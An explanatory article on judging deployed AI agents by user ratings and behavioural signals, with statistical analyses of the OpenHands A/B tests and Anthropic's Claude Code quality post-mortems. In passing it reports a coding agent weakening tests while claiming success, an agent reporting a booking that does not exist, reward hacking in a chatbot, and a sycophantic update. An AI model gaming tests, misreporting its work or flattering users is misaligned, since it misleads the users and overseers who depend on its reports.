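# Evaluating deployed AI agents by user feedback: what it detects and what it misses

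## How user feedback is used to evaluate a deployed agent

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps using tools that let it do things like read files, run programs or change database records. An agent is deployed once people outside the test environment use it for their own purposes. The developer, meaning the company or team that builds and runs the agent, then has to decide whether each new version is better than the last. Part of the evidence comes from users, who leave star ratings, press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, complain, reword their requests, and keep or discard what the agent produced. Evaluation by user feedback treats these responses as measurements of quality.

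Coding agents are a common example. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix a bug that makes some tests fail. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how one such agent handles this kind of request. The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. It then reports back. The full record of these steps, including what the agent saw after each, is called its trajectory and can contain dozens of actions. The programmer may read only the final report and perhaps the changed lines.

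The programmer can also interrupt the agent, type a correction, or rewind the files to an earlier state, and the developer may be able to record each of these actions. Rewinding reverses only file changes, so if the agent has altered a remote database, the programmer cannot rewind that change and the developer gets no undo signal.

### The feedback cycle

The developer releases a version of the agent, records how users respond, compares those responses with the responses to another version, changes something, and releases again. The change may be to the language model, the prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or the tools. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the Claude Code team started this way, iterating quickly on feedback from employees and outside users, and added systematic tests later. A team that relies on feedback alone has to wait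 for complaints, reproduce each problem by hand, fix it, and hope that nothing else broke. When users report that the agent feels worse after an update, the team cannot easily tell whether the update made it worse (a regression) or the reports are noise.

Comparing ratings over time is the difficult step because both the agent and the people rating it change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one deployed agent, found that changes in the mix of reviewers had hidden a real improvement, which became visible only after correcting for who had done the reviewing. The agent's performance also sometimes changed when the release log listed no new version. A difference between this month's ratings and last month's may therefore reflect a change in the reviewers, or a change in the agent that its version number doesn't show.

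### Kinds of signal

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on request or by a button. Its meaning is fairly clear, but pressing the button does nothing for the user's own task, and few people bother. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, examined 40,000 sessions with a mainstream Chinese AI assistant and found 65 dislikes, or 0.16%. On Meta's chatbot, users put a heart on about one message in a thousand, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. The response rate, the share of sessions in which the user leaves explicit feedback, can be higher when the interface asks for it: about 5% for OpenHands, the coding agent that Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) studied in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*

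Users who give feedback are also not a random sample. On OpenHands, they sent more messages per session than users who gave none. Anthropic notes that explicit feedback skews towards severe problems and that users rarely explain what went wrong. But such feedback reveals failures that nobody on the team had thought to test for, each with a real example.

A side-by-side preference is the user's choice between two answers to the same request. It avoids a problem with star ratings, which is that two people who like an answer equally may give it different scores. But it takes more effort from the user and differs from ordinary use, where people usually see one response at a time. Comparing agents is harder still, because two versions must each complete the whole task in separate copies of the files.

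A behavioural signal is something the user does that the developer reads as a judgement. Such signals are plentiful. In the same 40,000 sessions that yielded 65 dislikes, Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrased ones, and 756 cases where the next message came too soon for the user to have read the answer properly. These signals are hard to interpret, because a user who shares an answer may be praising it or complaining about it, and a user who repeats a request may only want a second answer to choose from.

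Follow-up messages seem more promising, because they have content. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. Most of it was negative, with users rewording the request, pointing out an error with or without a correction, or asking for something missing. But GPT-4o-mini, a small language model of the time, detected only 36% of the feedback the human annotators had marked, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained none.

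What user feedback shows also depends on which behaviour the developer counts. GitHub first tuned Copilot, its code-completion tool, for acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. GitHub added a second measure, the number of accepted characters that programmers leave in place. Broader signals, such as overall usage, are even harder to interpret. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring the use of AI inside companies, points out that a developer's monitoring shows when usage falls but not what kind of failure caused it.

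### A/B tests and offline evaluations

An A/B test randomly assigns users or sessions to two versions and compares the results. Because assignment is random and both versions run during the same period, a change in the audience affects both alike. Meta assigned users, while the OpenHands team assigned each new conversation, so one person could get both versions on different days.

Random assignment removes bias but not random error, which is large when few users give feedback. In a hypothetical test, each version handles 10,000 sessions, users rate 5% of them, and about 80% of the ratings are favourable. Each version collects 500 ratings, and the 95% margin of error on the difference in favourable ratings is about 5 percentage points. If users rated every session, the margin would be about 1.1 points. A/B tests also take days or weeks and expose users to any faults in the new version.

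An offline evaluation tests an agent on prepared tasks without live users. For code, the grading is often automatic. GitHub, for example, inserts the suggestions into existing projects and measures how often the projects still build and pass their tests. For other agents, the grader can inspect the state of the world after the agent finishes. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends with the message "Your flight has been booked". The message is part of the trajectory, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database, which an offline evaluation can check. The same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so developers repeat each task. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets three runs in a row right only about 42% of the time.

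Offline evaluations are repeatable and come before release, but they detect only what somebody wrote a test for, and the prepared tasks may not resemble what users ask. *Adoption Telemetry* notes that an agent can pass every benchmark and its intended users can still abandon it. Most large developers therefore combine methods. GitHub runs offline tests, then has its own programmers try the candidate models side by side, then runs A/B tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists much the same stages for the company's chatbot. Teams also use results from one method to improve another, as when they turn a failure that a user reported into a permanent offline test.

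### From judgements to a training target

Developers also train on human judgements, and for that they need a number for any output, including outputs that no person has looked at. A reward model supplies it. This is a model trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. In the standard version the judgements are comparisons, and the developer fits the scores r so that they predict which of two outputs, A or B, a person will choose:

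P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If outputs A and B have equal scores, the scoring model predicts a 50% chance that a person will choose A. The chance rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions. This is called the Bradley-Terry model, and chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. During training, the scoring model receives a penalty for each comparison, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If it predicted a 73% chance of A, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the scoring model to reduce the total penalty. The developer then trains the AI system to produce outputs with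 high scores.

At first, the judgements came from paid raters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people found comparisons easier in some of the tasks. They also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

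*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to a general-purpose language model. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs of responses to compare. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They had not written most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor could misunderstand what a prompt's writer meant.

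Live products can avoid that problem because the person judging the response is the one who made the request. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on the hearts that users gave to responses from Meta's chatbot. Because a heart rates one response rather than comparing two, the model estimates the probability that a single response will receive one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live A/B tests, so the score can also be used for offline evaluation. The version trained hardest on this score received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but it did worse on separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Over-optimisation also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". This is reward hacking, in which the system raises the measured score in a way that does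 not serve what the score was meant to measure. Once a developer trains on a signal, a rise in that signal is weaker evidence that the product has improved.

### Four meanings of a good rating

If the programmer with the bug gives the agent five stars, the rating shows that the programmer approved at that moment. It may also indicate three other things, any of which can be false even when the approval is genuine.

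User feedback may not show whether the agent succeeded at the task. A coding agent may report that all tests pass when it has weakened the tests and left the bug in place. Similarly, a flight-booking agent may report a booking when the database contains no reservation.

User feedback can differ from the user's considered interest, which is what they would endorse with fuller knowledge and time to reflect. For example, a user may approve a repair that works today but makes every later change to the program harder. The gap can be wider in conversation, because people often enjoy agreement and flattery that do them no good. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to its chatbot, even though users in an A/B test had liked it.

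The last question is whether the agent's effects on other people are acceptable. The programmer's customers do not rate the agent, though a careless repair may expose their data. Ratings can even favor behavior that harms third parties. Liu and colleagues observed that users tend to praise a model when it does not refuse an improper request, and that messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Han and colleagues found the same tendency in their reward model, which sometimes gave lower scores to correct refusals. Filtering the training data helped only marginally, so they relied on a separate safety score to counteract the problem.

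Ratings still carry some information. Users of Meta's chatbot who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week, and those who gave more thumbs-down were less likely. But continued use is closer to approval than to any of the other three.

### When a failure shows in feedback

Whether feedback can reveal a failure depends on five conditions. The user must be able to see the failure, be bothered by it, learn of it before giving feedback, be among those who give feedback, and belong to a group large enough to change the metric the developer monitors. This list is a framework for analyzing the cases from 2024 to 2026 below, not an established taxonomy.

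OpenHands asks for a rating each time the agent stops work, which ties the rating to a specific task that has just finished. But the programmer gives the rating before using the result for long, so it can't reflect a bug that surfaces a week later.

The probabilities of these conditions multiply, so ratings may reflect only a small share of failures. Suppose that a new version introduces a failure in 2% of sessions, that half of the affected users can see it, that 80% of those mind it, that half of those notice it before rating, and that 5% of those leave a rating. Out of 10,000 sessions, 200 contain the failure, but only two ratings reflect it. If 5% of all sessions are rated, those two are among 500 ratings and shift the favourable share by at most 0.4 percentage points, well within the margin of about 5 points in the earlier example. To reduce the margin to 0.4 points, the developer would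 need about 77,000 ratings for each version, which would take about 1.5 million sessions. Angry users may respond more often than contented ones, but the response rate would have to rise a great deal to make the failure detectable.

The fifth condition applies to averages. A single detailed complaint can expose a failure if somebody at the company reads it and can reproduce the problem. Behavioural signals relax the fourth condition, because they include users who never press a feedback button. They sometimes relax the third as well, as when a programmer removes the agent's code a week later. They still require the user to notice something and react to it.

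## OpenHands: comparing versions of a coding agent by star ratings

OpenHands is an open-source coding agent that people can use through a website. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues ran A/B tests there on more than 36,000 sessions with about 15,000 users to compare versions of the agent by their star ratings. Users rated about 5% of interactions, which gave the team 1,747 rated trajectories with an average of 4.07 stars out of five. To make the comparisons more precise, the team used a method called PULSE, which trains a model to predict the missing ratings and combines the predictions with the real ones. According to the team, this narrows the confidence intervals by about 40%, as much as nearly three times as many ratings would. The paper's appendices suggest that the true reduction is closer to 4%.

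### Collecting ratings and predicting the missing ones

A coding agent session has no obvious end, because the user can keep asking for changes until they close the browser tab. So OpenHands asks for a rating each time the agent stops. Asking after every action would keep interrupting the user, and asking at the end of the session might be too late because the user may have left. Amazon faced a similar problem with its voice assistant Alexa, which sometimes asks "Did I answer your question?" after a reply. *Large scale hybrid approach for predicting user satisfaction with conversational agents* explains that frequent requests annoy people, so Amazon limits them and trains a model to predict satisfaction in conversations where Alexa doesn't ask.

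PULSE predicts ratings from 15 features of a session. Two are the number of user messages and their overall sentiment. Eight cover the type of task and whether the agent misunderstood the user, ignored an instruction, did too little analysis, testing or debugging, left the work incomplete, or added things nobody wanted. The other five record progress through actions in git, which programmers use to save and share versions of their code. These actions include commits, which save a version, and pushes, which upload it to a shared copy.

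A small language model, GPT-5-mini, labels the sentiment, the task type and the seven failures. It reads only the user's messages and marks a failure if they contain evidence of one. If the agent skips an important test and the user doesn't notice, the model won't mark the failure. The predicted ratings therefore miss problems that users don't notice. They estimate what a user who left no rating would have thought of the session, without an independent check of the code.

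The team tried three kinds of predictor. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of 400 decision trees. Its predictions correlated at 0.29 with the real ratings on sessions it had not been trained on, so all 15 features together explain about 8% of the variation in ratings. Commits and pushes are among those features, so their own correlations with ratings are unlikely to be large. The team also asked a language model to read whole conversations and guess the rating. This worked less well, which the team attributes to the length of the conversations.

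### Prediction-powered inference

Treating the predictions as real ratings would carry the predictor's errors into the result. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method that avoids this. It starts with the average of the real ratings and uses the predictions only to adjust for chance differences between the sessions that were rated and those that were not.

Suppose the rated sessions of one version average 4.20 stars. The predictor, applied to those same sessions, gives an average of 4.15, and on the unrated sessions it gives 4.05. The rated sessions seem to have been slightly luckier than the rest, by 0.10 stars, so the corrected estimate is 4.10. In general:

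estimate = mean real rating + λ × (mean prediction on unrated sessions − mean prediction on rated sessions)

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) introduced the weight λ. The estimate includes the full correction when λ = 1 and does not use the predictions when λ = 0. In the example, a weight of 0.5 would give 4.15.

The correction introduces no bias as long as rated and unrated sessions come from the same distribution. The two averages of predictions then have the same expected value, so their difference is zero on average, however poor the predictor is. For example, if every prediction is one star too high, both averages rise by one star and the error cancels.

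Whether the correction also reduces random error depends on the predictor. With n rated and N unrated sessions, the variance of the estimate is:

σ²(Y)/n + λ²σ²(f) × (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ Cov(Y, f)/n

Here Y is the real rating and f the predicted one. The first term is the ordinary uncertainty of an average of n ratings. The second is noise that the predictions add. The third is noise that they remove, because a sample that happens to contain many contented users will usually have high predictions too. The expression is a quadratic in λ, and it is smallest at λ = Cov(Y, f) / [σ²(f)(1 + n/N)]. Putting that weight back in gives:

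smallest variance = σ²(Y)/n × [1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)]

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real ratings. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance. With 5% of sessions rated, N/(n + N) is 0.95, and a correlation of 0.29 multiplies the width by √(1 − 0.95 × 0.084), or 0.96. The interval becomes about 4% narrower. As a rule of thumb, Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, put the saving in ratings at ρ², which is about 8% here. For estimating an average, they describe this as a fundamental limit on how much predictions can help.

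### Who leaves a rating

OpenHands users who left ratings sent more messages than those who didn't, so the rated and unrated sessions do not come from the same distribution. If the chance of a rating depends only on things the developer records, such as the number of messages, the developer can correct for the difference by giving extra weight to the rated sessions that resemble unrated ones. But if it depends on satisfaction itself, for instance because disappointed users leave without rating, every method tested in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) is biased, including a plain average of the ratings.

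Random assignment removes this bias from a comparison only if the bias is the same in both versions. Suppose that two versions each satisfy the user in 80% of sessions. With version A, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating. With version B, dissatisfied users are half as likely as satisfied users to leave one, because they give up sooner. The share of favourable ratings will be 80% for A and 89% for B, although the two are equally good, and collecting more ratings would make the developer more confident that B is better.

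OpenHands sessions in the comparison averaged 19.2 user messages with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 13.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5. If some GPT-5 users gave up before rating anything, the ratings may understate how much users disliked it.

### What the comparisons found

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4, and Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5, all released in 2025. It also tested whether showing users the agent's plan raised ratings, and compared two memory settings, in which the agent accumulated 80 or 120 steps before condensing its history. The study reports the differences in percent:

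| Change | Ratings alone (95% interval) | With PULSE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9 (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0 (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5 (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9 (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Plan hidden to plan shown | +5.3 (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1 (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Memory limit of 80 to 120 steps | +3.2 (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8 (−1.6 to 13.2) |

On ratings alone, the only statistically clear result is that users rated GPT-5 lower than Claude Sonnet 4. The 7.5% gap is between 0.3 and 0.4 stars, depending on how the team converted stars to percentages. PULSE's narrower intervals also make the improvement from the newer Claude model and the benefit of showing plans statistically clear.

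The other features of the GPT-5 sessions are harder to interpret. The share of sessions with a code push fell from 61% to 45%, which the team takes as a sign that users did not think the changes were worth keeping. But all seven failures were less common with GPT-5. Incomplete work, for example, fell from 46% of sessions to 35%. GPT-5 may have failed less often, but the failure labels come from users' messages, so users who wrote fewer messages may also have left less evidence of what went wrong.

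Showing the plan had almost the same effect on message counts, which fell from 19.2 to 13.2, though this drop could be chance (p = 0.07). This time, however, ratings rose. The team interprets fewer messages as disengagement in the GPT-5 test, yet says plans improved engagement. Its discussion also mentions an increase in messages where the appendix shows a decrease. Users may write less because the agent isn't helping or because it has finished the job.

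Pushes are no easier to interpret. They fell along with ratings in the GPT-5 test, but they also fell slightly when the team showed plans (61% to 55%) and when it moved to the newer Claude model (50% to 48%), even though the average rating rose both times. A developer who judged by pushes instead of ratings would have drawn the opposite conclusion about these two changes, although both drops in pushes are small enough to be noise. Commits barely changed in any of the three tests. Cursor, a company discussed below, trains on a related signal, which is whether users keep an agent's edits.

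For the memory settings, the team first ran an offline evaluation on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Of the 22 that the grading software could evaluate, the agent solved 16 with the 80-step limit and 15 with the 120-step limit. The A/B test showed no clear difference either, but its interval runs from a 4.7% loss to an 11% gain, so the result doesn't establish that the settings are equally good.

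### Ratings and benchmarks

The team also compared ratings with seven benchmarks, each matched to a type of task that users brought to the agent. For the change from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5, the differences in percent were:

| Task | Change in ratings | Change in benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | +4.0 | +21.8 |
| Fixing failed automatic checks | +24.1 | +28.9 |
| Fixing problems in existing code | +7.5 | +1.8 |
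| Fixing vaguely described problems | −6.1 | +15.8 |
| Research | −7.8 | +14.6 |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Writing a program from scratch | −17.9 | +19.0 |

GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks, but users rated it lower on four of the seven types of task and lower overall. Benchmark results and user ratings differed most for programs written from scratch. A developer who chose a model by its benchmark results would have released one that users liked less.

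The paper describes ratings and benchmarks as negatively correlated in this comparison, giving the correlation as −0.18 in a table and −0.11 in the text. The seven rows above give +0.30, so if they are right, both printed values are wrong. Removing just the row for failed automatic checks would change the correlation to −0.35. Seven pairs are too few to settle even the sign. Each rating difference is also uncertain, since the team required only 35 ratings in each batch, and with 35 per version the margin of error would be more than half a star. For the change between the two Claude models, the paper reports a correlation of 0.66, close to the 0.63 that its table gives, but this too is based on only seven pairs.

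Some disagreement is to be expected because most of these benchmarks check the result, while users also respond to how the agent communicates and how much work it leaves them. The OpenHands team acknowledges that ratings may not fully capture the quality of the work and suggests also measuring whether the agent resolved the issue. The customer-service case below directly compares satisfaction with verified success.

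### Why the intervals are too narrow

PULSE narrowed the intervals by 39.5% on average across the four tests. By the formula above, that would take a correlation of about 0.8 between predicted and real ratings, rather than 0.29. The team says that the reduction varies because the predictor explains some samples better than others. An appendix gives the reduction for each test and each kind of predictor, and these figures point to a different explanation:

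| Test | Rated sessions per version | Reduction with logistic regression | Reduction with random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 542 and 731 | 3.6% | 61.5% |
| Plan hidden and shown | 231 and 243 | 4.2% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 | 231 and 133 | 5.5% | 26% |
| Memory limits of 80 and 120 steps | 73 and 52 | 2.8% | 5.5% |

The session counts are inferred from the paper's other tables, which give the frequency of each failure to four decimal places. For instance, a frequency of 0.2771 fits 64 sessions out of 231, and a total of 231 fits all the other frequencies for that version. The headline figure of 39.5% is the average of the random-forest column. Logistic regression, a simpler predictor with a correlation of 0.24, gives reductions of about the size the formula allows.

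The sessions in the first two tests add up to 1,747, exactly the number of rated trajectories. The forest's reductions in those tests would need correlations above 0.9, but it achieved only 0.29 on the full set of these same sessions. It can't have predicted their ratings that well unless it was trained on them.

The likely explanation is that the team trained the forest on all 1,747 ratings and then used it to predict those same ratings. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. Prediction-powered inference uses the predictor's errors on the rated sessions to estimate how accurate it is, and a forest makes small errors on ratings it was trained on.

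The size of the effect also fits this explanation. Each tree in a random forest normally trains on a random resample of the data that includes any given session about 63% of the time. If the trees trained on a session reproduce its rating, the real rating makes up about 63% of the forest's prediction, and only about 37% of the rating's deviation from the average remains as error. The interval would then be about 63% narrower, close to the reported 61.5% and 65%. In the GPT-5 test, only the Claude sessions seem to have been in the training data, and the same reasoning gives a reduction of about 20%, compared with the reported 26%. In the memory test, neither version's sessions were in the training data, and the reduction is 5.5%. Logistic regression has too few parameters to memorise individual ratings, so training it on the same sessions does little harm.

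The usual remedy is cross-fitting. The developer divides the rated sessions into, say, five groups and predicts the ratings in each group with a model trained on the other four. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this is essential because no session's own rating may influence its prediction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) developed the approach for cases where no separately trained predictor exists, as on OpenHands. The OpenHands team used five groups in this way to measure the correlation of 0.29, but the appendix to its paper doesn't specify which predictions went into the confidence intervals.

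Double-dipping is therefore an inference from the published tables, and it doesn't explain why the margin of error, using ratings alone, is larger for the comparison of the two Claude models (7.9%) than for the GPT-5 comparison (6.2%). The Claude comparison appears to rest on three and a half times as many ratings, so its margin should be much smaller. Perhaps only some of those ratings came from the A/B test.

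If the true reduction is about 4%, the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 is no longer statistically clear. The benefit of showing plans is not clear either, though it comes close. The finding that users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 does not depend on PULSE.

### What 150 ratings per version can resolve

The paper's figures suggest that individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2 stars. With 150 ratings for each version, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 × √(2/150), or 0.14 stars, and the 95% margin of error is 0.27 stars. The developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.39 stars. Predictions with a correlation of 0.29 would lower that difference to 0.37 stars. At a response rate of 5%, each version needs about 3,000 sessions to collect 150 ratings.

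Such a test would detect a difference the size of the one between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 roughly 60 to 80% of the time, so this is close to the smallest difference it can reliably detect. Detecting a smaller difference of 0.2 stars takes about 570 ratings per version, and 0.1 stars takes about 2,300. Collecting 2,300 ratings takes about 45,000 sessions per version, which is more than the whole OpenHands study had.

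The comparison also cannot detect serious but uncommon failures. A fault that lowers a session's rating by three stars would have to occur in about 13% of rated sessions to lower the average by 0.39 stars. If a new version deleted users' files in 1% of sessions, and each of those ratings fell by three stars, the average would fall by 0.03 stars. The developer could expect one or two of the 150 ratings to come from those users.

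## Claude Code: quality losses that users noticed before internal tests did

In March and April 2026, heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse, ignoring instructions, taking shortcuts and making more mistakes on complex work, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026). At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problem in offline evaluations or in its employees' own use of the agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post-mortem of 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the language model.

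### Less reasoning by default

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons before it acts. More reasoning usually improves the work but takes longer and uses more of the user's allowance. Anthropic set the default to high when it released its Opus 4.6 model in February. Some users then complained that the model reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default on 4 March. In the release note, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, the company called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness".

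So the change was itself a response to user feedback. Users notice a frozen screen immediately, but they notice slightly poorer reasoning only when the work goes wrong.

Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added start-up notices and a selector that made the setting easier to change, but most users stayed on medium. Some of them didn't know about the setting, so staying on medium wasn't reliable evidence that they were content. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, defended the change on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, saying that a dialog had announced it. One user replied that they hadn't known about it until the output "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day of work as a result.

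Anthropic dates the reversal to 7 April, but the entry for that day in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) covers only Team and Enterprise customers and those who pay by usage or connect through a cloud provider. Individual subscribers on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 got the high default back about two weeks later, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026). For Max subscribers who stayed with Opus 4.6, the lower default lasted nearly seven weeks rather than five.

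### Reasoning lost in resumed sessions

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so the model has access to the reasons for its previous edits. Anthropic caches recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper and faster, and clears them after a period without use. A user who returns after more than an hour has to wait while the model processes the whole conversation again. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to shorten this wait by deleting old reasoning once, when the session resumed.

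Because of a bug, the program kept deleting all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the program also deleted the reasoning behind that step. The agent had less and less record of why it had chosen its course, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints that usage limits ran out too quickly.

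Code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use all failed to reveal the bug. It appeared only after an hour's pause, so a test that starts a fresh session for each task could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other, a change in how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions even when the team tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. Anthropic's automated code reviewer later found the bug when running on the newer Opus 4.7 with all the relevant code, but not when running on Opus 4.6.

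Some users routinely work in resumed sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case". The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) had 11 such sessions open when he read the post-mortem, and estimates that he spends more time prompting in them than in new ones.

### A limit on length

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Because the model tends to be wordy, the company added a system prompt instruction limiting it to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During its investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

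Users helped only indirectly here, by complaining enough to prompt the investigation. A loss of this size is hard to measure even offline. If a change lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 77%, the developer needs about 2,900 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

Outsiders who monitor the agent have the same problem. In a January 2026 Hacker News thread, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, confirmed an earlier fault that had lasted two days. In the same thread, a co-author of the SWE-bench benchmark said that one outside tracker ran only 50 tasks, once a day, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. At a success rate of 80%, the margin of error on 50 runs can be as large as 11 percentage points.

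### The faults of 2025

Anthropic had a similar episode the year before. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the servers that run its models. In one, starting on 5 August, some requests for Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

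The second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. The third came from a compiler, the program that translates the company's code for its chips. A model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and the fault sometimes removed the most probable one. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first complaints came in early August and were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, as reports became more frequent.

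| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or withdrawn | Days in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted text | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Missing likely words | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | 9 to 18 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April, later for some | 34 or more |
| Lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

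In 2025, about four weeks passed between the first complaints and the diagnosis. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew the last of the three changes on 20 April, more than six weeks after complaints began in early March. An engineer quoted by LeadDev points out that the public explanation came about seven weeks after the first change.

These totals need some care, because two of the three changes in 2026 had not been made when the complaints began. The lower default also needed no diagnosis, because Anthropic knew what it had changed. It took five weeks to accept that users preferred the old setting. The 2025 faults are easier to compare. The one that put foreign characters on the screen lasted 8 days, while the routing fault, which only made answers worse, lasted 30.

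### How an average dilutes a fault

Suppose that users approve of 90% of sessions, and that a fault lowers approval to 70% in the 5% of sessions it affects. Overall approval becomes 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 70%, or 89%. A drop of 20 points for the affected users has become a drop of one point in the average. The number of ratings that each version needs is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

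Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates of the two versions. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For approval rates of 90% and 89%, n is about 14,700. At OpenHands' 5% response rate, reaching that n takes about 295,000 sessions per version.

If the developer looks only at the affected group, the rates are 90% and 70%, and about 60 ratings per version are enough. Collecting them takes about 1,200 sessions from that group, or 24,000 sessions in all. But the developer has to know which group to examine. Sessions can differ in many ways, such as model, device, length and time of day, and a developer who checks 100 groups will get about five false alarms.

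The formula also suggests why complaints rose sharply at the end of August 2025. If each misrouted request lowered approval by the same 20 points, detecting the original fault from average ratings would have taken about 560,000 ratings per version. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, about 1,600 would have been enough.

Some users were much worse off than average. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages usually went there too. This didn't change the average, but it made the decline more obvious to those users. Others had no trouble at all, and Anthropic received contradictory reports.

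### Complaints as a way of detecting faults

Users often complain that a model has got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, and that the company denied any significant change. Some Hacker News users suggested that people just come to expect more of a model as they get used to it.

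A developer therefore has to look for a rise in complaints above the usual level. Suppose it normally receives 400 a week. Chance alone moves that number by about 20 (the square root of 400) in either direction, and outages or news coverage move it further. If one in every 200 affected sessions leads to a complaint, a fault that affects 20,000 sessions a week adds 100 complaints and would probably stand out. A fault that affects 4,000 sessions adds only 20, which would probably be lost in the normal variation.

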